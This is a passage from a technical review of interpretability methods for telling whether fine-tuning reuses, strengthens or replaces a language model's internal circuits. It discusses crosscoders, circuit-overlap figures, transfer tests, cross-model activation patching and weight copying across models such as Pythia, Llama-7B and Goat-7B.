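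- **Complete shrinkage.** If a feature contributes only weakly to the base model, representing it there may reduce the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty. Training then shrinks the base vector to zero, and the feature's contribution ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.
- **Latent decoupling.** The crosscoder represents a shared concept with a chat-only feature, while one or more other features represent it in the base model. Splitting one feature into a chat-only and a base-only copy leaves the penalty unchanged, so the objective doesn't favour the shared version.

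Their test, latent scaling, fits the supposedly chat-only feature to the base model's activations. It finds the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β · f(x) · d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

where f(x) is the feature's activation on input x and h_base(x) is the base model's activation vector. The same fit to the chat model gives a second multiplier. Their ratio is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. To distinguish the two errors, Minder and colleagues repeated the fit on separate parts of the activations. A high ratio in the reconstruction error indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio in the reconstruction itself indicates decoupling. They counted a feature as chat-specific if the first was below 0.2 and the second below 0.5.

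An L1 crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most failed the test. A BatchTopK crosscoder, trained on the same layer, replaces the L1 penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest activations across each batch of inputs. Without the penalty, nothing pushes weak base vectors towards zero, and duplicate features have to compete for a limited number of places. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

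An intervention by Minder and colleagues supported this. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers and measured how far the output was from the chat model's. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the upper half of the 3,176 features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap on the first nine response tokens measured, while the lower half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half.

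Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created a feature or changed which inputs an existing one responds to, because each feature has one activation for both models. Some of the difference between the models may concern format, since 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers of the chat template. Over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the chat model's behaviour as its features did.

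These errors also affect the interpretation of *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, which used crosscoders with an L1-type penalty. It found that most features had similar vector lengths in the base and tuned models. This finding is fairly reliable because the penalty tends to create false differences. The paper also found that supervised training introduced many specialised features and reinforcement learning introduced fewer, but this needs to be checked with latent scaling.

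### Drawing only the difference

A crosscoder at one layer gives the two models a common list of features but no edges. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, came closer to comparing graphs before and after real fine-tuning. They left the base model's MLPs in place and trained a transcoder at each layer to supply what fine-tuning had added:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_tuned(x)

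One study compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version trained on reasoning transcripts. Replacing the tuned model's MLPs with the base model's changed the most likely next token 28.5% of the time. Adding the transcoders reduced this to between 9% and 14%.

Their attribution graphs contain only the added features, with the base MLPs carrying signals between them. One graph covers a case where the model produced "Wait" just after reaching a correct answer. The main contributors were features that promote hesitation words and features active on the chat template. No added feature appeared to check the answer. Much of the remaining influence on the hesitation features came directly from the input tokens through the base model, which suggests that new output features relied on representations the base model already had.

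Two interventions supported the graph. Removing the two groups of features, which make up 2.4% of the added features, cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. Adding only those groups to the model with base MLPs raised the frequency from almost zero to 8.2 per 1,000 tokens. Both interventions used the tuned model's attention weights, so they don't show whether the features would work with the base model's attention.

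This method gives no overlap figure, because every feature in the graph is part of the change. No study appears to have published an overlap between attribution graphs before and after ordinary fine-tuning. The nearest figure comes from *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), where only 7% to 27% of SAE features changed their activation after fine-tuning on narrow datasets. That percentage covers all the SAE's features, many of which may never be active on the test text, so it isn't comparable with the 94% of nodes that appeared after a factual edit.

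The simplest way to measure overlap may be to avoid learned dictionaries and use MLP neurons as nodes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs this way in *ADAG*. Each neuron has the same position in both models, and using neurons leaves no reconstruction error. Neuron graphs may also not be much worse than transcoder graphs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that, with 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but another did not.

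As with heads, a neuron shared by both graphs may have changed its function. The ADAG graphs also hold attention patterns fixed and have no nodes for attention heads. If fine-tuning changed where a head attends, the edges would change, but the graphs would not show why. A study would need to compare attention patterns separately.

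## When different circuits perform the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the study of common and rare words mentioned earlier, provides the most detailed evidence that low overlap doesn't necessarily mean a new mechanism. It compared circuits extracted from the same model for the same task, then tested whether the circuits that looked different also worked differently.

### One copying task, 75 circuits

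The task is to continue a repeated sequence. Each prompt begins with five random words and a sixth word. Ten unrelated words follow, then the first five again. A model that recognises the repetition should output the sixth word. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the repeated five, so the model has no pattern to continue.

The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data, from low to very high, with 703 lowercase words in each. They matched the bands for word length, because rare words tend to be longer. A control condition drew on all four bands, weighting each word by its frequency. For each of the five conditions, they generated three separate sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

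Having three circuits per condition provides a repeat-extraction level. The table compares it with the similarity between circuits from different conditions.

| Model | Jaccard within a band | Jaccard between bands | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
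| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

Word frequency affected which edges ACDC selected, since the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero in every model. But most of the variation was also present between circuits from the same frequency band. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same band shared about 56% of their edges, and two from different bands shared about 54%. A study with only one circuit per band would have found a similarity of 0.37 between the circuits for rare and common words, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of two mechanisms.

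### Whether the extra edges do different work

If a model used different mechanisms for different bands, a circuit from one band should do badly on the others. In the four larger models, circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on their own band and 86% to 95% on the others.

Circuits transferred better in one direction than the other, which these averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. The rarer bands' own circuits averaged about 83% on those bands, about 11 points higher. The study attributes the asymmetry to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words had more edges. That seems likely, since the asymmetry reversed in four of five models on subject-verb agreement, a second task where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. Comparing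 circuits of equal size would be a more direct test.

The researchers also tested the edges that differed. They called the edges found in all five conditions the universal core and those found in only one condition band-specific. They ran the core alone, then added one band's specific edges and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other bands divided by the gain on the edges' own band. A value of 1 means the edges help other bands as much, on average, as their own, and a value near 0 means they help only their own.

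| Model | Core alone, as a share of full circuit accuracy | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 71% | 12.2 | 9.9 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160m | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410m | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1b | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 | 0.97 |

Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points, so the added edges were useful, but not mainly to their own band.

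However, this test may have included edges that are shared between bands. In all five models, the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, to two decimal places. That would be surprising if the researchers had added only edges unique to one band, which the study elsewhere describes as contributing almost nothing, but we would expect it if they had added every edge in that band's circuit outside the core. Many of those edges also belong to other bands' circuits, so some of the transfer would be automatic. The results for whole circuits are safer evidence because they don't depend on how the researchers defined band-specific edges.

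A less strict core, made up of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the performance gap between the universal core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges unique to one band were unstable, with only about 1% appearing in all three extractions, compared with 57% to 82% of the universal edges.

The replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99. In Pythia-410m, circuits from different bands even overlapped more than circuits from the same band (0.69 versus 0.63).

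### How small a difference the test could detect

By the study's estimate, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It could easily miss a smaller advantage. The estimate assumes that the 15 comparisons per model are independent, but they come from only three draws, so the test may be less sensitive than estimated.

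The test found a statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in every model. The researchers attribute this to how they removed edges, which was to give them values from the corrupted prompt, because the advantage vanished when they set removed edges to zero. But with zeros, the added edges raised accuracy by less than half a point on any band in the three largest models, so there was almost nothing to compare. With average values, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, though too variable to be statistically significant. It therefore seems premature to dismiss the small advantage as an artefact. The bands appear to share most of their computation, though a small part may depend on word frequency.

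### Exchanging internal states

The researchers also ran interchange interventions on the full models, without using any circuit. They took the residual stream at the final position of a prompt from one band, put it into a run on a prompt from another, and checked whether the model output the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Success rates for exchanges within a band and between bands differed by at most 0.4 points.

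This shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence about how the model finds the answer, because the reported figures come from the layer where the exchange worked best, which was the final layer in Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m. By then, the model has nearly finished the computation, and two different mechanisms could write their answers in the same form. Exchanging an intermediate state, such as the signal that marks a repeated word, would test the mechanism more directly.

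### A control with two real mechanisms

To check that the transfer test could detect a difference, the researchers built a case where they knew one existed. They trained ten small four-layer transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it, while after the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised during training.

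Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while disabling the MLP blocks did the reverse. The researchers extracted circuits only from these six.

| Circuits compared | Jaccard similarity | Accuracy when exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different draws | 0.789 | Nearly unchanged (ratio 0.999) |
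| Different rules | 0.211 | 0.577 |

The test scored each rule's answer against the other rule's answer, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other rule, with a transfer efficiency of −0.06. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in tiny models chosen because their mechanisms were cleanly separate. It might miss a partial difference in a large pretrained model.

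The overlap figures would also have distinguished this control from the frequency experiment if someone had measured the repeat-extraction level. On the earlier scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is the repeat-extraction level, the circuits for the two rules score about 0.11, compared with about 0.95 for circuits for different frequency bands in Pythia-1.4b.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

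The result of a transfer test depends on which edges keep their normal activations when the circuit runs. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges do, while in source-level evaluation, all of a component's outgoing edges do if the circuit contains at least one of them.

The second rule is much more permissive. A head in the first layer of Pythia-1.4b has 392 outgoing edges in the study's graph. If a circuit includes just one of these edges, source-level evaluation keeps all 392, so the head's output can reach the answer by routes that the extraction method excluded.

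In Pythia-1.4b, the universal core's accuracy was about 97% at source level and 12% at edge level, a gap of 85 points. In Pythia-70m, source-level accuracy was 22 points higher. The gap for a complete circuit would be much smaller, because the full Pythia-1.4b circuits reached 88% at edge level.

Researchers can test a base model's circuit in the fine-tuned model by keeping or removing either whole components or individual edges. Many published tests use whole components. Passing such a test shows that the old components are enough when they keep all their outgoing connections, but not that the old edges alone are enough. A report of edge overlap therefore also needs a transfer test on individual edges.

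Even edge-level evaluation can miss some differences. In this study, a circuit includes an edge at every token position or at none, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions without the test detecting it.

### Changing the inputs and changing the weights

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs, not the weights, so its results apply to fine-tuning only by analogy. They show that an extraction method can return quite different circuits when the computation is mostly the same, but not that this happened in any particular fine-tuning study.

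The analogy is weakest for the transfer tests. All the circuits for one Pythia model come from the same network, so an edge shared by two circuits connects components with identical weights. After fine-tuning, the head at either end of an edge may read or write something different. An old circuit could then fail in the new model even if all its edges still ranked highly.

### Why the extraction selects different edges

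Part of the study's explanation is that ACDC keeps only one of two interchangeable edges, and a small difference between prompts can change which one it keeps.

In an invented example, a model's answer depends on three edges. Edge S finds the answer, and edges P and Q can each carry it to the output. ACDC tests P, then Q, then S, and removes an edge if doing so increases divergence by less than 0.010. It runs twice, with slightly different prompts.

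| Edge tested | First extraction | Second extraction |
|---|---|---|
| P | Increase of 0.009, removed | Increase of 0.011, kept |
| Q | Increase of 2.0, kept | Increase of 0.008, removed |
| S | Increase of 2.0, kept | Increase of 2.0, kept |
| Circuit | S and Q | S and P |

Which route survives depends on a difference of 0.002 in one measurement. The two circuits have three distinct edges between them and share only one, a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, even though they come from the same model and each would work on the other's prompts. Q looks unimportant in one extraction and essential in the other because its measured effect depends on whether P is still present.

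Suppose that the second extraction came from a fine-tuned model. The same result could mean that both routes still worked and a tiny change in the measurements reversed the choice, or that training broke Q and left only P. Both cases produce the same two lists of edges. Running the circuit of S and Q in the fine-tuned model would distinguish them, because the circuit would work only in the first case.

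Real edges near the margin seem to behave like P and Q. As a separate measure of importance, the researchers ranked all edges by EAP-IG score and set the cut-off rank at the number of edges in the ACDC circuit. The median universal edge ranked well inside the cut-off, at 0.39 to 0.50 of that rank. The median band-specific edge ranked just outside it in Pythia-70m and at more than three times the cut-off rank in Pythia-1.4b.

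Backup heads, such as the backup name movers in the indirect-object circuit, create a less obvious version of the problem because they can compensate when other heads are removed. Later work calls this kind of compensation the Hydra effect. If ACDC tests an ordinary name mover's edges first, a backup head may compensate, so the test shows little damage and ACDC removes those edges. It must then keep the backup's edges, so the finished circuit reproduces the answer by a route that the intact model may hardly use.

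These explanations don't require two completely separate mechanisms. When the researchers removed a circuit's edges and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and below 0.5% for the other six. A separate working route outside the circuit would have survived, so the alternatives probably share essential parts, as the two circuits in the example share S. The researchers say they can't tell whether the models contain several independent pathways.

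Hanna and colleagues suggest that a circuit should be relatively unique if it is both faithful and complete, meaning it includes everything the model uses for the task. The complete circuit in the example would be S, P and Q, and every extraction that aimed for completeness should find it. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from searching for the smallest circuit that works. Completeness is hard to test, because it requires comparing the circuit with the model under many different ablations.

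### Counting every valid circuit

In a very small network, researchers can list all the circuits that work instead of relying on a search. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to test identifiability, meaning that the evidence allows only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subgraph as a standalone network.

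The search found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, even though the densest circuits were left out to save time.

The count of 85 probably overstates the variety, because adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit produces another perfect circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove many of these, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

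The same problem appeared in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The network was too large to search completely, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. However, networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, and the number fell as gates were added, up to four. Language models learn many tasks, so the growth in valid explanations with network size may not carry over to them directly.

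Repeated extractions disagree partly because a network can have many valid circuits. In their later work on extraction noise, Méloux and colleagues point out that this non-identifiability shows up statistically as high variance.

### Overlap as a guide to function

If overlap were a good guide to shared computation, it should predict whether one task's circuit works on another. Hanna and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small with nine tasks. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran it on the other eight.

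The overlap between two tasks' circuits correlated with each circuit's faithfulness on the other task, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. Much of this correlation came from the least and most similar pairs of tasks. Most pairs of unrelated tasks had edge similarities of 0.05 to 0.15, and their circuits mostly failed on each other's task. Closely related tasks, such as different versions of greater-than, had edge similarities of around 0.4, and their circuits transferred well.

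At intermediate levels, node overlap was a poor guide to whether one task's circuit would work on another. The circuits for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems") and for naming a capital's country had a node similarity of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Two versions of the greater-than task had a similar node overlap, 0.64, but each version's circuit worked well on the other.

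The category circuit was much larger than the others, which probably explains why it worked on more tasks. It also matters which edges two circuits share. The edge from the input to the first MLP block was essential for many tasks, so losing that one edge could do more damage than losing many others.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Evidence from models whose weights are changing comes from pretraining. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training, but they did not study fine-tuning.

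Individual heads changed function while the models' performance stayed roughly constant. In Pythia-160m, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series (such as "Friday" after "Thursday"), lost that behaviour late in training, just as another head developed it.

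Tigges and colleagues checked whether the algorithm for identifying indirect objects had also changed. At each checkpoint they tested, they identified the heads for each step again, disabled them, and compared the damage with that from disabling every head that could affect that step. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and the heads that write the answer for more than 70%. These shares stayed fairly stable after the circuit had formed, even as the heads changed.

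An overlap figure would have counted each change of head as a loss and a gain, even though the steps stayed the same. The stability in this study is only approximate, however, because with a share of 50%, other heads could still contribute substantially and in changing ways. Indirect object identification is also simple enough that there may be few other ways to do it, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks could behave differently. Fine-tuning usually introduces a new kind of data or a new objective, which might change a model's algorithm more than continued pretraining does.

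### When low overlap does suggest a change

Redundancy explains differences between circuits that share a core much better than it explains circuits that have almost nothing in common. In the frequency experiment, the edges found in all five conditions made up 27% of the average circuit in Pythia-1.4b and 74% in Pythia-70m. For redundancy to explain the similarity of 0.008 between Qwen and Dream on Countdown, nearly all the strongest edges would need equally good replacements. This is possible, but it is simpler to suppose that training changed the computation, especially since the circuit's centre also moved almost 12 layers earlier.

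A shift in depth alone is weaker evidence. The Pythia models reached their answers later for rare words than for common ones, by about 29% of the network's depth in Pythia-1.4b, or seven of its 24 layers. The researchers measured this by converting the residual stream into logits after each layer. The result shows that timing can shift considerably while circuits remain largely interchangeable, although this measure differs from the centre of a circuit's attribution.

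Failed transfer is stronger evidence of a different computation, because it shows that the differing edges matter. In the two-rule control, the circuits overlapped far less than repeated extractions did, and each failed on the other's rule. The unrelated tasks in GPT-2 small also combined low overlap with failed transfer. A fine-tuning study that found both would have good evidence that the computation had changed, as long as a second circuit from the same model passed the same transfer test. Without that check, the failure might only mean that the extracted circuits were too incomplete to work on any new prompts.

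## Testing whether the mechanism itself changed

To find out whether fine-tuning changed the computation, researchers take something from either the original or the fine-tuned model, such as its circuit, activations, weights or attention patterns, and use it in the other. They try to distinguish three outcomes. In reuse, the same components do the same job about as strongly as before. In strengthening, they do the same job but affect the output more. In replacement, the model reaches its answer differently.

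The table gives the simplest form of each result, roughly in order of the work each test takes.

| Intervention | Reuse | Strengthening | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run each model's circuit in the other | Both circuits work in both models | The base circuit works in both and scores higher in the fine-tuned model | Each circuit works only in its own model |
| Remove shared edges, or edges found only after fine-tuning, from the fine-tuned model | Removing shared edges does most of the damage | The same, from a higher starting score | Removing the new edges does most of the damage |
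| Patch the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model | The score hardly changes | The score rises | The score doesn't rise, or it falls |
| Copy the base model's weights into the fine-tuned model's circuit | Behaviour hardly changes | Behaviour moves towards the base model's | The model loses the ability |
| Swap attention patterns between the models | Behaviour hardly changes | Each model moves towards the other | Both models lose the ability |

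### Running each model's circuit in the other

This test takes little extra work because the circuits already exist. The researcher measures the base circuit's faithfulness in the fine-tuned model and compares it with the faithfulness of the fine-tuned model's own circuit and of random circuits of the same size. Testing both directions is useful because, in the anchoring study, a base circuit sometimes worked in the instruct model when the instruct circuit mostly failed in the base model.

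Passing this test shows that the old connections are enough to produce the fine-tuned model's current behavior. They may still do something different from before, because the circuit runs with the new weights. When Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to give the wrong name, many of the same heads produced the opposite answer. The original circuit could closely match that model even though its function had changed, so it helps to record the circuit's answers as well as its faithfulness.

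A failure says little about training if circuits from the base model also fail in the base model on new prompts.

Prakash and colleagues ran this test on entity tracking. Each prompt says which object is in each of seven boxes, then asks about one box, as in a shorter version: "The apple is in Box F, the cup is in Box Q. Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, in four groups:

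- **Structure readers** collect information about the part of the prompt that describes the box in question.
- **Position detectors** use it to work out where the correct object is in the prompt.
- **Position transmitters** carry that position to the last token.
- **Value fetchers** use the position to attend to the object and copy it to the output.

They ran this circuit in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on user conversations, Goat-7B on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat-7B on arithmetic without LoRA. They also extracted a 175-head circuit from Goat-7B and ran it in all four models. The table gives accuracy on 500 prompts.

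| Model | Full model | Llama-7B circuit | Goat-7B circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The Llama-7B circuit recovered 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The same heads reached an accuracy of 0.73 in the fine-tuned Goat-7B, compared with 0.66 in Llama-7B, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened the circuit. But this increase accounts for only 0.07 of Goat-7B's 0.16 gain in accuracy, and the rest needed heads outside the original circuit.

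In the reverse test, Llama-7B unexpectedly scored 0.77 with only the heads in Goat-7B's circuit active, well above its normal accuracy, although its weights were unchanged. Prakash and colleagues suggest that some heads outside that circuit make the correct answer less likely. If so, part of the benefit of arithmetic training may come from reducing this interference, not from better object tracking.

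This version of the test was permissive because it kept whole heads and every MLP block. The random circuits were also an easy baseline to beat. They scored 0.00 to 0.02, well below the 0.14 expected from guessing among the seven objects, so the model probably could not do the task at all with them.

Overlap alone would have suggested a much larger change. The two circuits share 54 heads when heads are matched within each group, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.28. Because the circuits differ in size, the similarity could be at most 0.41, and two random sets of heads would share only about four. Retention is 0.75 and the new share is 0.69, so the circuit kept most of its heads and added many more. The paper calls the Goat-7B circuit approximately a superset of the original, which seems generous because a quarter of the original heads are missing from their groups.

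Five of the 18 missing heads were value fetchers in Llama-7B and appear among Goat-7B's position transmitters, which act at the same token as the value fetchers. These heads may have changed roles, or they may have been classified differently in the search. Counting them as shared raises retention to 0.82.

### Removing shared and new edges separately

Researchers can test which edges the fine-tuned model depends on by removing three sets from it in turn: the shared edges, the edges found only after fine-tuning, and the edges found only in the base model. Removing the last set should do little damage if the fine-tuned model has stopped using those edges. Kong and colleagues made part of this comparison on one task.

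The sets should match in size and attribution scores. Researchers should also measure the damage on an unrelated task, because some shared edges support many tasks.

Removing a shared edge can also disconnect a new one. Suppose fine-tuning adds a path through head D that begins with a shared edge from head A. Removing the shared edge also disables the new path, so the test overstates the old path's contribution. Running the shared edges alone and then adding the new ones would show how much each set contributes.

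Backup heads have the opposite effect, because they hide the importance of what was removed. Removing all the value fetchers from Llama-7B reduced the full model's accuracy to 0.19 and the 72-head circuit's accuracy to 0. Removing the position transmitters left 0.23 in the full model and 0.02 in the circuit. Other heads in the full model can therefore make up for a little of the loss. If fine-tuning strengthens these backups, removing the shared edges will seem to matter less, even if the model still normally uses them.

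### Patching activations across models

Unlike ordinary activation patching, cross-model activation patching keeps the prompt the same and moves an activation between two models:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the outputs of the chosen heads.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, replacing those heads' outputs with the saved values.
3. Measure how much the base model's accuracy changes.

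Before using this method, Prakash and colleagues checked what each group of heads carried by patching between prompts. If a head carries the answer's position, patching in its output from a prompt where the answer comes first should make the model name the first object in the current prompt. This happened with 14 of the 20 position detectors and 5 of the 7 position transmitters. All 40 value fetchers carried the object itself. The groups had the same functions in all three fine-tuned models.

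They then patched each group's activations from Goat-7B and FLoat-7B into Llama-7B. Patching the value fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and patching the position transmitters' outputs also improved it substantially. Prakash and colleagues concluded that arithmetic training had improved the positional information that the circuit uses to find the object.

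The value-fetcher result is weak evidence of where the improvement began, because these heads write the answer and their outputs already include the benefit of any better signal from earlier heads. The position-transmitter result is better evidence, because in that test Llama-7B's own value fetchers had to use the patched signal. It also suggests that the two models represent position in compatible ways. Patching Llama-7B's transmitter outputs into Goat-7B would be a useful check, since accuracy should fall if the gain depends on that signal.

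A failed patch is harder to interpret. Training may have changed the computation, or it may have moved the same information to a different direction in activation space, where the base model's later heads don't read it. Patching from each model into the other doesn't distinguish these cases, because both patches would fail in either one.

It also matters whether researchers patch a head's output, which includes everything the head writes, or its attention pattern, which controls only which tokens it reads from. Chhabra and colleagues patched both between the original GPT-2 small and fine-tuned versions. After three epochs of training on the greater-than task, the circuit was mostly the same. An important head in layer 9 still wrote directly to the logits and influenced the MLP block in its layer, so they concluded that its mechanism hadn't changed.

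### Abilities that remain after the behaviour disappears

A model can stop showing an ability that it still has. Jain and colleagues studied this with small models whose abilities they knew in advance. They built some of these models with Tracr, a library that turns a short program into transformer weights. One of them counted how often a certain letter occurred in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter.

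In some of the training data, the two counts always differed by the same amount. If every string has two more b's than a's, a model that can already count a's doesn't have to learn to count b's, because it can count the a's and add two. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. The fine-tuned model then computes g(f(x)), where f is the original ability and g is the wrapper. Testing the model on strings where the difference isn't two shows whether it learned to count b's, because a model that relies on the wrapper gets those counts wrong.

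They also looked for the original ability inside the fine-tuned models. Pruning a few weights or neurons often brought it back, and a linear probe could still read the old answer from the activations. Further training on some of the original data restored the old behaviour after only a few steps. The pruning result seems the most convincing, because deleting a few weights is unlikely to teach a model to count, whereas further training could.

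Similar results appeared in models that learned their abilities from artificial grammars and in language models trained on simple stories. However, the counting experiment deliberately included a regularity that made a wrapper useful, so it doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning produces wrappers.

A wrapper could make a transfer test misleading. In the counting example, a base circuit without the wrapper would return the number of a's, while the fine-tuned model returns the number of b's. The circuit would have low faithfulness to the fine-tuned model even though the original counting mechanism was intact. Researchers could detect this by checking whether the circuit still gives the base model's answer.

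*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied how preference training with DPO affects toxic language, a more realistic setting than the counting tasks. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, DPO bypasses the model's pretrained ability to produce toxic language without removing it.

Circuit extraction would probably miss a bypassed ability, because components that are no longer active have little effect on the output. Low overlap and a failed transfer test would then look like replacement. Researchers could distinguish bypass from replacement by patching the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model at the point where the bypass begins. If the old behaviour returns, the components after that point can still produce it.

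### Copying weights between models

Gupta and colleagues combined several of these tests in their study of caving, where a model gives up a correct answer because of a hint. They studied four kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. They replaced each head's output with its output on the prompt without the hint, then counted how many changed answers became correct again.

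They then restored the eight most effective heads together, on changed answers held out from the search. This reversed 92% of the changed answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while restoring random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because a fifth of its test answers had also been used to choose the heads. In Qwen-2.5-14B, restoring eight heads reversed only 44%, so the effect isn't always concentrated in so few heads.

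Those were instruction-tuned models. To test whether post-training had created the heads' function, Gupta and colleagues copied weights from base models into fine-tuned ones. They used six heads, a different set from the eight above. Three were "readers", which attend mostly to the letter of the hinted option. The other three were "writers", which have a large effect on the answer but attend mostly to other tokens.

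Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads, or one whole attention layer, into the supervised Tulu-3-8B model changed caving from 0.80 to between 0.81 and 0.82. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2b, the same change lowered caving from 1.00 to between 0.95 and 0.99. Caving started at 1.00 because the test used only prompts on which that model caved.

As a positive control, they copied weights from the supervised model into the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Copying the MLP blocks of the first two layers raised caving in chat format from 0.21 to 0.57, and copying all of the first 12 layers raised it to 0.90. Copied weights can therefore change caving. But the control copied much larger and earlier parts of the network than the six heads in the main test, so it doesn't show how sensitive that test was.

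A head copied from one model into another receives its inputs from the second model's layers. In this invented example, a head's attention score is the strength of its incoming signal multiplied by the head's own weight.

| Model | Incoming signal | Reader's weight | Score | Score with the base reader's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First fine-tuned model | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
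| Second fine-tuned model | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |

The first fine-tuned model attends three times as strongly as the base model, but copying the reader's weight has no effect because the change happened earlier in the network. The second model has the same attention score as the base model, yet copying the weight quadruples the score. The effect of copying a weight therefore doesn't measure how much the model's attention changed. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues claim only that the copied weights don't explain the difference in caving.

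A test on the base model gives more direct evidence that the heads could already do this. Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question made the Llama-3.1-8B base model cave more in chat format, with no change to its weights. Restoring the outputs of the six heads reversed 53% of the resulting answer changes, compared with at most 7% for random sets of heads. Most of the effect came from the writers, and restoring the readers alone reversed only 2%.

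### Swapping attention patterns

Gupta and colleagues next asked how the final reinforcement-learning stage strengthens the effect of hints. For both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, they compared the DPO checkpoint, from before that stage, with the checkpoint after it. They ran one checkpoint on a prompt but replaced its attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the lowest layer containing a reader head, with the other checkpoint's patterns on the same prompt. The rest of the model used its own weights.

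They measured susceptibility, which is how much a hint raises the probability of the wrong option it points to. The result of a swap is the fraction M of the difference between the checkpoints that it moves:

M = (S_swapped − S_own) / (S_donor − S_own)

S_own is the checkpoint's normal susceptibility, S_swapped is its susceptibility with the other checkpoint's attention, and S_donor is the other checkpoint's normal susceptibility. If a hint raises the wrong option's probability by 0.20 in the original checkpoint, 0.24 after the swap, and 0.26 in the other checkpoint, M is 0.67.

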